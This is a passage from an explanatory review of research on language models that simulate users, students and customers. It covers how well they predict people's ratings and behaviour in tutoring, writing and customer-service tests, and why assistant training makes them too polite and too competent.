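The choice of model matters about as much as the profile. With the same interaction-style profiles, the correlation in tutoring ranged from 0.65 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the student to 0.77 when GPT-4o did. For documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest correlation, at 0.74. A developer who switches to a newer model can't assume that the published correlation still applies.

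### Habits the simulated users couldn't copy

GPT-4o also judged whether each simulated user matched the attributes in its profile. In tutoring, simulated students most often failed to match people's use of conjunctions and math notation. The real student in the harmonic mean lesson typed "x,x or y,y", while the simulated one wrote its variables in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting math. In document writing, simulated users had the most trouble copying grammar mistakes and sentence fragments. Developers train these models to write correct, well-formatted text, which probably makes it harder for them to imitate informal or incorrect writing.

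Simulated users matched real users' use of conjunctions and sentence fragments more closely when the profile also covered interaction style. Someone who gives minimal answers will naturally write in fragments, so a model that imitates this behavior can also reproduce the grammar.

But simulated users matched the interaction attributes in a profile less well when the profile contained more information. Dou and colleagues conclude that models struggle to follow so many instructions at once. A full tutoring profile has 29 style descriptions of two or three sentences each, plus the student's knowledge of every concept.

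Message lengths support this explanation. Simulated students with a full profile wrote 34.7 words per message, while those with only the interaction style wrote 23.5, although both profiles described how long the person's messages were. Repeating the length range elsewhere in the prompt cut the full-profile messages to 18.5 words and raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.74. The model could follow the length instruction but had probably lost track of it in the full profile.

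### People disagree with each other too

The 34 pairs of people who took the same problem to the same tutor often differed in their ratings as well as their answers, and so did the ratings of 186 such pairs in document writing:

| How the two people differed | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the interaction different ratings | 85.3% | 78.5% |
| Ratings more than one point apart | 55.9% | 41.9% |
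| Only one reached the right answer | 35.3% | – |

Some of the disagreement in ratings probably comes from how people use a ten-point scale. The difference in answers can't be explained that way. About 66% of all the lessons ended with the right answer, so two lessons picked at random would have different outcomes about 45% of the time:

$$2 \times 0.66 \times 0.34 \approx 0.45$$

This fell only to 35% when the tutor and problem were the same, and with 34 pairs even that drop could be due to chance. Lesson outcomes seem to depend heavily on the student. Dou and colleagues take this as a reason to model people individually instead of simulating one typical user.

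It also limits how well any test can predict a single conversation. For single tutoring conversations, the interaction-style profile raised the rank correlation only from 0.27 to 0.36. For documents, the correlation was 0.31 without a profile and 0.33 with the full one.

### How much of the error comes from the rater?

Giving the rater real conversations lets us estimate how much of the error comes from the rater. Dou and colleagues tried five models as raters and chose GPT-4o, whose ratings of real tutoring conversations had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings over the 27 groups. For real document conversations, the correlation was 0.89. Even a simulated user that copied people perfectly would therefore be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.83 in tutoring, and the actual figure of 0.77 is close to that. In document writing, the correlation fell much further, from 0.89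 to 0.70, so more of the error there seems to come from the simulated user.

For single tutoring conversations, the main problem may be how well models rate the tutor, rather than how well they simulate the student. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models with 4 to 27 billion parameters scored the assistant after every turn of SimulatorArena's real conversations. In tutoring, the correlations between the models' average scores and the person's own ratings were between 0.38 and 0.44. That is little better than the 0.36 from simulated lessons, although these models could see exactly what the real student had written. GPT-4o is probably a better rater than such small models, so the comparison is rough.

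Naous and colleagues also trained some of these models to react as users do. Before each message, the trained model writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, with a score from 1 to 5. For documents, training raised the correlation of the 12-billion-parameter model from 0.16 to 0.33. For tutoring, training made little difference, and the largest model's correlation fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39.

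Another worry is that GPT-4o may have favored itself as a rater, since it was also the simulated user and one of the assistants under test. Dou and colleagues checked for this. GPT-4o scored its own tutoring highest, but three of the other four raters and the people who took the lessons also put GPT-4o first. Its high score therefore doesn't look like favoritism.

### Ranking nine assistants

A developer choosing a tutor may not need profiles. The version without a profile ranked the nine tutors almost exactly as people did (0.97), and all 11 versions scored at least 0.85.

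The same comparison for the nine writing assistants gives correlations of only 0.17 to 0.47, with 0.37 for the full profile. To see how low this is, imagine a test that puts the two Phi-3 models at the bottom in the right order and shuffles the other seven at random. The squared differences in rank would add up to 56 on average, so the expected correlation would be:

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 56}{9 \times 80} = 0.53$$

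None of the 11 versions did as well as that.

This is partly because people's own ranking is so uncertain. The averages of the best seven assistants are within 0.37 points of each other, with 51 conversations each, so another group of people could easily have ranked them differently. Even so, SimulatorArena gives no evidence that simulated users can choose between good writing assistants based on how the conversation went.

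Pearson's correlation for the same nine assistants is much higher, at 0.93 with the full profile, probably because Phi-3 medium scored so far below the rest. A test that gives one very bad assistant a very low score can have a high Pearson correlation even if it ranks the others poorly.

The 27 groups may also make the agreement on documents look better than it is for this purpose. Each group pairs one of nine assistants with one of three document types. If people tend to give lower ratings when writing blog posts than when writing emails, a simulated user that reproduces this difference will agree with people to some extent, even if it can't tell the assistants apart.

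A developer comparing writing assistants would do better to have simulated users rate the finished documents than the conversations. Over the nine assistants, the correlation between simulated users' document ratings and people's was 0.90 with the full profile and 0.57 without a profile, though nine assistants are too few to be sure of either figure.

Other research also suggests that users' behavior in writing tasks is hard to simulate. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulated users and found that all of them matched real users' behavior less closely in writing than in coding.

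### Eighteen assistants, and a second comparison with people

Dou and colleagues tested 18 assistants on 50 math problems and 51 document topics, using the simulated user that had worked best for each task. GPT-5 ranked first overall, with ratings of 8.89 for tutoring and 8.96 for documents, and correct answers in 90% of lessons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus followed. The researchers ran these 2025 models with little or no reasoning, setting GPT-5 to minimal effort and giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the smallest thinking budget it allowed. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well those models would have tutored with more reasoning, or of how well current models would do.

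The differences near the top are small. GPT-5 scored 90% and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 82%, a difference of four problems. In the document conversations, 17 of the 18 assistants had ratings between 8.82 and 9.10.

Seven of these assistants had also taken part in the human study, which allows another comparison. In each cell, the first figure comes from people and the second from the test with simulated users:

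| Assistant | Rating as tutor | Correct answers | Rating as writing assistant | Rating of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 / 8.84 | 78% / 76% | 8.45 / 9.02 | 8.29 / 8.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 / 8.66 | 66% / 76% | 8.47 / 9.06 | 8.45 / 8.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 / 8.60 | 65% / 84% | 8.53 / 9.04 | 8.53 / 8.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 / 8.56 | 64% / 76% | 8.63 / 8.98 | 8.41 / 7.98 |
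| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 / 8.08 | 70% / 64% | 8.49 / 8.98 | 8.24 / 8.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 / 6.48 | 50% / 46% | 8.67 / 8.82 | 8.20 / 7.53 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 / 6.35 | 79% / 51% | 5.92 / 5.57 | 6.14 / 7.50 |

Simulated users' ratings put all seven tutors in the same order as people's ratings did. This is good evidence for the method, especially since the problems were no longer the ones people had chosen for each tutor. The ranking based on finished documents also agrees fairly well with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

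For the share of correct answers, the rank correlation is about zero. GPT-4 Turbo has the highest share with simulated students but the fifth-highest with people, and Phi-3 medium falls from first to sixth. Each share from the human study has a standard error of around seven percentage points, so many of the differences between tutors could be due to chance. Even so, a developer can't rely on this test to find out which tutor gets the most students to the right answer.

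For the writing conversations, the rank correlation is also about zero. People rated Llama 3.1 8B second-highest of the nine assistants, but it ranked second from last of 18 in the simulated test.

### Does the simulated student get the same answer as the person?

The 427 lessons in the main experiment allow a more direct check on answers, since each simulated student repeated a particular person's problem with the same tutor. Dou and colleagues measured the agreement with the F1 score. For wrong answers, it combines two shares:

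- precision $P$: when the simulated student got the problem wrong, how often the person had too
- recall $R$: when the person got it wrong, how often the simulated student did too

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They calculated the same score for right answers and averaged the two. The average was 0.61 without a profile and 0.67 with the interaction-style profile. Guessing "right" at random in 66% of lessons would give about 0.50, so the simulated students predict who will succeed better than chance, but not by much.

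The profile raised the score for wrong answers from 0.46 to 0.58 but left the score for right answers at 0.76. Predicting that every student would succeed would have scored 0.79 on right answers but identified none of the students who failed.

### How solid is the 0.77?

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 27 groups. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.77, and 0.26 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.61 without a profile. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the approximation treats the groups as independent even though each tutor appears in three of them.

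Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement, since both versions used the same tutors and problems. Dou and colleagues tested the difference directly and found it statistically significant for both tasks. But they compared the baseline with the best of eight profile versions, which they chose using the same data, so some of its lead is likely luck. Comparing the two on new conversations would remove that advantage.

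A more serious problem is that each profile comes from the conversation it is then used to predict. Suppose a tutor explains badly and the student becomes hesitant and frustrated. GPT-4o may record this as the student's usual way of interacting. When the simulated student talks to the same tutor, it acts frustrated too, and the rater, which takes the student's feedback into account, gives a low score. The simulated and human ratings would then agree partly because the profile already reflected the real student's reaction to that tutor.

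Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, one of which was lasting dissatisfaction. When simulated users with this fault went on to meet other agents, agreement with the real ranking of agents fell by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. In SimulatorArena's main experiment, the simulated user meets the same assistant again, so this fault could raise agreement instead.

This problem affects the test of 18 assistants less because every assistant faced the same profiles. A profile of a frustrated student would lower all the tutors' scores. The perfect match in the order of the seven tutors is therefore more convincing than the 0.77.

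The direct solution would be to build a profile from one of a person's lessons and test how well it predicts another. Dou and colleagues report no such test, although their workers averaged almost seven lessons each. Their website also offered a second problem on similar concepts to students who felt they had solved the first. The paper gives no results for the second problem, but the students' answers could help show whether profiles carry over and whether the students had learned anything.

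The method came first at ranking agents in the comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, which gives it some outside support. They took the real ranking from about 1,000 separate sessions per agent, so it didn't depend on the conversations that were simulated, but those sessions weren't math lessons.

The participants in SimulatorArena were experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, and none were pupils with homework to do. Each had completed at least 1,000 tasks, with an approval rate of 98% or more. They earned about $20 an hour and chose problems that interested them, from difficulty levels that the researchers had picked to suit adults. A 12-year-old might give up after one confusing explanation, or just want the answer. A simulated user with a profile taken from a patient, paid adult wouldn't show how a tutor handles such a pupil.

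## How do simulated users behave unlike real ones?

Simulated users tend to write longer, more polite messages than people do, give more information at once, and stay cooperative when something goes wrong. In customer-service tests, most of them also make the assistant look more successful than it is with people. The most detailed evidence comes from the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent.

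The 451 participants all lived in the United States and were aged 18 to 80. Each read a task instruction next to a chat window and played the customer it described. They ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished, then filled in a survey. The study collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared them with conversations by 31 simulated users: 27 general-purpose models and four models that researchers had trained to play users or sound human.

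### Four differences

The word lists that Zhou and colleagues used are simple. For example, a message counted as uncertain if it contained "maybe" or "not sure". The table gives one result from each of the four groups of behavior they measured:

| What they counted | Simulated user | Its figure | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | GPT-4o | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Identifiers per message, such as emails and order numbers | UserLM-8B | 4.8 | 2.6 |
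| Messages expressing uncertainty | GPT-4o | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Messages changing approach | GPT-4o | 19.1% | 8.4% |

GPT-4o almost never writes the short replies that make up more than a quarter of people's messages. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person finished the task in eight messages and GPT-4o in three.

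Full sentences make the agent's job easier because they repeat what the customer wants. If the agent proposes several changes and the customer answers only "No", the agent has to work out which change was wrong.

Giving a lot of information at once should also help the agent, which then has fewer questions to ask and fewer chances to look up the wrong order. In a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

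UserLM-8B's high count is weaker evidence that extra information helps, because the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people. The count includes anything that looks like an identifier, whether or not it is correct or useful. It may be high because UserLM-8B repeats τ-bench's detailed instructions, since Naous and colleagues trained it on only short statements of a user's aim. UserLM-8B also sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

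The effect of uncertainty is less clear. GPT-4o often hedged even when it had all the facts. When it played a customer who wanted to exchange a luggage set, its messages included remarks about perhaps being "cursed with bad luck" and hoping its email address would work this time, which an agent can ignore. But when the agent asked the person returning the air purifier to identify the order, they answered "I am not sure", and the agent had to find it some other way. A simulated user can therefore sound twice as uncertain as people without making the task any harder. UserLM-8B instead expressed certainty too often, in 10.6% of its messages compared with 1.0% for people. A customer who sounds sure of a wrong detail could lead the agent to act on it.

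When GPT-4o plays the user and something goes wrong, it tends to apologize and suggest another way forward. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human customer said so, gave another number, and later repeated "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the same customer, a reservation it had named turned out to be for a different trip. It apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation anyway.

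A simulated customer who apologizes and suggests a next step helps the agent recover from its error. But too much cooperation can make a task fail. For example, if the customer agrees to add bags to a reservation that has none in the answer key, the database will end up with a wrong entry.

Not every simulated user changes approach too often. On the sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini changed approach in 8% of its messages, compared with 12% for people. The measure covers all messages, not just those that follow an error, so it also counts cases where customers changed their minds.

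*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests assistants in interactive visual worlds, provides similar but limited evidence. It reports frustration or hostility in 3.2% of people's utterances and 0.1% of simulated users' utterances, but the human figure represents only about five of 154 utterances. The difference was larger in how often users described what they were about to do, which simulated users did in 23.8% of utterances and people did in 1.3%. These descriptions give an assistant information it would normally have to infer.

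### How much easier is the agent's job?

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, according to τ-bench's automatic check. A developer who relied on the higher figure would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations and get about 36 with real users. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and Zhou and colleagues describe these models as an "easy mode" for the agent. It succeeded less often with the four specially trained models, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to more realistic behavior.

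It isn't clear how much each difference in behavior contributes to the gap, because the study didn't change one behavior at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like GPT-4o, gave fairly realistic success rates even though its writing was very unlike people's. It scored 26.4 out of 100 for communication style, but its calibration error was 8.1 percentage points, as low as the error between groups of people.

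The gap has probably persisted with newer models, though its current size is uncertain. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play the customer, compared with 63.6% when people do. The figure for people appears to come from Zhou and colleagues, who used GPT-5.2 as the agent, while *MIMESIS* used GPT-5.5. A stronger agent might have done better with people too, so the difference of about 20 points is probably an overestimate.

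The newer models also still differ from people in communication style, scoring between 48.1 and 59.8 on the same measure. Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. With two small Qwen3.5 models as customers, the agent's success rate was about 15 points lower than with people.

### The people were acting too

The participants in the τ-bench study were playing customers, not trying to get their own money back. A real customer might be angrier or have to search for an order number that the participants could read off the screen. Either would make the agent's job harder, so the true gap could be larger than 14 points.

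Role-playing could also make the gap look too large. If a participant misreads the instructions or forgets the second of two requests, the check records a failure even if the agent did everything it was asked. A model playing the customer would avoid some of these failures by following the instructions more exactly, without being easier to serve in any other way.

The researchers filtered out poor role-playing, which may also have removed some realistic behavior. GPT-5 judged whether each participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Some real customers are careless or impatient, and they are probably among those who differ most from simulated users.

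Real customers can give up, but *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer stops only when it has achieved its goal. The human participants it was compared with were also supposed to continue until they thought the task was finished, so the comparison can't show how many customers an agent would drive away.

All the conversations with people used one agent, GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test for five of the simulated users with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and their order on the User-Sim Index stayed nearly the same. But no people talked to Gemini, so they had to reuse the human results from GPT-5.2.

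### Higher ratings for the same service

Language models also rate the agent differently from people. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people's ratings was about average among the models they tested. On the same tasks and survey questions, GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on how human it seemed and 0.83 points higher on whether the customer would use it again, but 0.15 points lower on whether it had completed the task.

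A developer who used these ratings would overestimate how much customers liked the agent and slightly underestimate how often they thought it had succeeded. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating wouldn't correct both errors.

The automatic check isn't a good substitute for people's judgments either. When it recorded a failure, 70.6% of people said the agent had succeeded, and when it recorded a success, 33% said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. People were therefore no more likely to report success when the check recorded one. Zhou and colleagues found a Cramér's V of 0.168 between the check's results and people's judgments, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one fully determines the other).

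Correct refusals explain some of the disagreement. If the rules forbid a refund and the agent explains this, it can pass the check even though the customer gets no refund. Of the conversations in which people said policy had prevented the agent from helping, 81% counted as successes.

People can be wrong about the outcome too, since they can't see the database. A customer may believe an exchange went through when the agent recorded the wrong item. The 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure how often the agent produced the required result, not how many customers were satisfied.

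### Coding and writing

Customer service is a narrow setting, and word lists miss a lot. Mehri and colleagues studied coding and writing with a different method. They took 5,000 real conversations for each task from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had 24 simulated users pursue the same goals. A language model then described the user's behavior in each conversation:

- how the user made requests, responded to the assistant and gave background information
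- the user's communication style
- what each message did, such as giving information, agreeing or thanking

A program sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior. To check that the clusters made sense, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

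If $P_c$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q_c$ is the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \ln\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{P_c + Q_c}{2}$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no clusters in common. Here are some of the results, with a second set of real users for comparison:

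| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

If there were only two kinds of behavior, a divergence of 0.466 would mean that 94% of real users behaved one way and 94% of simulated users behaved the other way. For 0.246, both figures would be about 84%. Of the 24 simulated users, only UserLM-8B, whose training data also came from WildChat, came closer to real users in writing than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

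Simulated users matched people better in what they asked for than in how they wrote. For GPT-5.4 in writing tasks, the divergence was 0.330 for requests and 0.343 for background information, but 0.517 for communication style.

The clusters also show which behaviors a simulated user misses and which it adds. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced users who wrote tersely, gave orders and treated the assistant as a tool. It added too much enthusiasm and gratitude and too many greetings and farewells. But it wasn't simply agreeable, because it did reproduce users who rejected a proposed solution or pointed out an error.

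This supports the finding from τ-bench that simulated users are too wordy and polite, but the two studies differ on which models are most realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest divergence in coding but ranked 27th out of 31 on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM-opinion, one of the specially trained models, nearly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding but came last on the index. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user will be realistic on another.

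Some of the divergence may come from the assistants, because the real users had talked to ChatGPT models and the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. Real users might have behaved differently with Qwen too. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't correct for this, because both had used ChatGPT models. The simulated users also received only a short summary of each person's goal, without the background the person would have had in mind.

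### Why do they behave like this?

The leading explanation is that these models were trained to be assistants. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to give helpful, complete and well-written answers. But a model playing a user often needs to say little, leave things out, and stick to a goal when the assistant suggests something else.

Naous and colleagues found signs that simulated users behave unlike real ones in two tests with 2,000 questions each. In the first, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer 61% of the time. In the second, the assistant didn't know the answer and offered help with something else. GPT-4o gave up its original question 29% of the time, compared with 5% for UserLM-8B. The tests have no figures for people, who might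 also sometimes guess an answer or accept a new topic.

Models trained as assistants also rarely ended conversations where real users had. The researchers gave each model a single score that combined how many of the real endings it matched with how often it ended a conversation when the real user had continued. The four assistant models scored between 1 and 15 out of 100, while UserLM-8B scored 64.

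If assistant training is the cause, a better assistant won't necessarily be a better simulated user. The τ-bench results fit this. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the User-Sim Index, well above the 61.7 of the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Claude Opus 4. But in the coding and writing tests, larger models in the Gemma and gpt-oss families were consistently closer to real users than smaller ones.

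A more direct test is to compare a model before and after assistant training. Naous and colleagues trained models to predict users' messages and got better results starting from a base model, which hasn't had assistant training, than from an assistant. The larger of the two assistants was a worse starting point than the smaller one.

Mehri and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as simulated users in writing tasks. The base model diverged less from real users (0.557) than the assistant did (0.609), which supports the explanation that assistant training makes simulated users less realistic. But two sets of real users diverged by only 0.020, so assistant training accounts for only a small part of the gap in this test. Small base models also follow instructions poorly, which may have made this one a worse simulated user. The researchers call the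 result preliminary because it covers one model and one task.

A test's rules can also make a simulated user cooperative. A simulated customer that has to keep talking until the goal is met will seem patient regardless of how the model was trained.

### Asking for a more difficult customer

One might expect to fix these differences by describing them in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 25 airline tasks and 25 shopping tasks. The new prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. It moved some behaviors closer to people's and others further away:

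| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error, in percentage points | – | 18 | 29 |
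| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite but far too uncertain, and it showed less emotion even though the prompt called for frustration. Exaggeration is a known problem with such prompts. Phan and colleagues cite RealUserSim results in which handwritten directions made simulated users overact, though how much depended on the model.

Some of the fall in the index may be due to chance, because its scores are very sensitive to rare behaviors. Suppose each of the 50 conversations had eight messages from the customer. Then 1.3% would be about five emotional messages and 0.7% about three. That difference of two messages lowers the Dice score for emotion from 100 to 70:

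$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 0.7}{1.3 + 0.7} = 70$$

The increase in calibration error is more worrying because that measure doesn't depend on word lists. After the change, the simulated customer was less polite and gave its information more gradually, but the agent's success rates with it were further from those with real people. Zhou and colleagues tried only one prompt on one model, so they don't rule out that prompting could work.

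## Can a language model play a student who does not know the answer?

A language model cannot reliably play a student who does not know the answer. It can sound confused, but it usually gives correct answers to questions that real students get wrong, and it seldom makes the mistake that a particular student makes.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* calls the problem the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be right and to correct itself, then ask it to make the kinds of mistakes that learners make. According to the paper, this is difficult because a model can't discard a method it has learned, so the method still shapes its answers when it plays a beginner.

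The paper sets three requirements for a simulated student. Take the old subtraction bug, in which a pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger:

- The simulated pupil makes the error wherever it applies, answering 25 for 52 − 37 and 45 for 81 − 46.
- Its mistakes and explanations keep following from the same gap in knowledge, so it doesn't suddenly borrow correctly because the tutor has reworded the question.
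- It otherwise performs at the pupil's level. It gets 68 − 25 right, and it neither fails at random nor uses algebra.

A simulated student for testing tutors must also improve when a tutor teaches it well, and only then.

### What this does to a tutor's score

Here is an invented comparison of two tutors, showing the share of students who solve a problem:

| | Good tutor | Poor tutor | Difference |
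|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Simulated student who already knows the answer | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| Simulated student who fails at random | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

The simulated student who knows the answer makes both tutors look excellent and nearly hides the difference between them. With 50 lessons per tutor, the difference for real students is about three times its standard error. The simulated student shows a difference of only 2 points, which is less than half its standard error, so a developer would conclude that the choice of tutor hardly matters.

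The simulated student that fails at random solves 55% with either tutor, which is also the real students' average over the two. It has level fidelity, because it succeeds as often as real students do, but no effect fidelity, because its results don't change with the tutor. A simulated student that solved 50% with the good tutor and 20% with the poor one would be too weak, but much more useful for choosing between them.

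Something like this may have happened in SimulatorArena. The simulated students solved about as many problems as people did, but ranking the tutors by the simulated students' success rates gave an order unrelated to the ranking based on people's success rates.

### Writing down what the student knows

The remedy that *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* proposes is a written specification. It should list the concepts, strategies and resources the student can use at a given moment, the source of the student's errors, and how all this changes during teaching. The paper sorts simulated students into five levels, according to how their designers have specified them:

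- They have specified nothing.
- They have given the student a fixed set of knowledge or errors.
- The student's knowledge changes with an outside signal, such as its place in the curriculum.
- Explicit, stable misconceptions cause the student's errors.
- They have fitted the student's knowledge, and the way it changes, to data from real learners.

A SimulatorArena student with a knowledge profile is at the second level. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that such a profile stays fixed during the conversation. If the profile says that a student struggles with reciprocals, the model has to decide when an explanation has been good enough to change that.

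A specification lets others check whether a simulated student behaves as intended, but it doesn't make the model comply, and the paper reports no experiments on whether models can. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes one way of enforcing a limit, which it presents as work in progress. A second model would estimate the probability that someone with the student's background knows a given fact or method, and would let the answer through with that probability. The same paper also reports that models without assistant training reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do.

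### "Act like a 5th grader"

The simplest way to limit what a model knows is to ask it to act younger. Balog and Bakken (2026) tested this in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, using 71,789 reading-test answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They gave six models the same texts and questions and told them to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always answer correctly.

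Real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models simulating them answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. The real pupils' scores varied widely, but nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to the maximum. More capable models imitated pupils less well. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 98.5% correctly, compared with 97.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Writing the instructions in Norwegian didn't help. When Balog and Bakken asked two of the models to play a below-average student instead, one largely failed to do so.

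*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong models beat the average student at every grade when they were not told to perform below their ability. Prompting them to answer like a student in a particular grade changed their performance, but no combination of model and prompt matched students in both subjects at every grade.

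Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could see. In one version, the model reads the text, writes down at most four facts, and then answers from those notes without the text. In the other, it sees the question first and looks for at most two relevant facts. The limits come from research on how much people can hold in working memory, not from fitting the pupils' scores.

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows how closely the difficulty of each question for the simulated pupils tracked its difficulty for real ones, using Pearson's correlation:

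| Compared with real pupils | Gap in average score | Correlation of question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| Prompt only | 27.9 points | 0.24 |
| Four facts from the text | 3.7 points | 0.30 |
| Two facts for each question | 23.8 points | 0.46 |

With four facts, the simulated pupils got about as many questions wrong as real pupils did, but not the same ones. For all six models, this version tracked question difficulty less well than random guessing did. Guessing probably tracks difficulty fairly well because of the question formats. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question but rarely when several boxes need ticking, and real pupils also found the questions with several boxes harder.

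Dropping facts at random also worked about as well as letting the model keep the most important ones. Balog and Bakken therefore claim only that limiting the amount of information brings the model's scores closer to pupils' scores, not that the model reads or remembers as a child does.

This method would be hard to transfer to a math lesson. Researchers can take away the text that contains most of the information needed for a reading test, but a model's knowledge of how to solve an equation is in the model itself.

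### Predicting a real student's next message

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones message by message. They used about 1,900 online chats from Eedi, a learning platform, in which trained human tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice math problems. At each point in a chat, a model read the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. The researchers then compared it with what the student had actually written, using seven measures:

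- **Dialogue act:** whether both messages do the same kind of thing, such as answering a math question, asking for information or going off topic
- **Correctness:** whether both answers are right or both wrong, if the tutor asked a question
- **Error:** whether the simulated student makes the same mistake, if the real student made one
- **Knowledge:** whether both messages suggest the same change in the student's skills
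- **Meaning** and **wording:** two separate measures of how similar the texts are
- **Tutor's reply:** how likely the simulated message makes the reply that the real tutor gave

The knowledge measure relies on another model, which estimates from the conversation how well the student has mastered each skill. Scarlatos and colleagues sort the changes in these estimates into five equally large groups, numbered 0 to 4. If skill $k$ falls in group $q_k$ after the real message and $\hat{q}_k$ after the simulated one, the similarity over $n$ skills is:

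$$1 - \frac{1}{4n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |q_k - \hat{q}_k|$$

The simulated students scored between 0.81 and 0.88, but always choosing the middle group would already score about 0.70. The measure only compares estimates based on text, so it can't show that a student learned anything.

The researchers tried two ways of making a simulated student. They prompted large models, giving some of them a personality description or an example chat. They also fine-tuned (further trained) two small Llama models on real students' messages. They then trained some of these models again, rewarding messages that scored high on the seven measures.

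One more prompted model, which they call the Oracle, received a summary of how the real student behaved in the very conversation it was simulating. This gave away information about the student's errors, so it served as an upper limit for prompting. The table shows how often each simulated student matched the real one on the first three measures:

| Simulated student | Dialogue act | Correctness | Error |
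|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, personality | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, example chat | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and rewarded | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1, summary of the real student (Oracle) | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |

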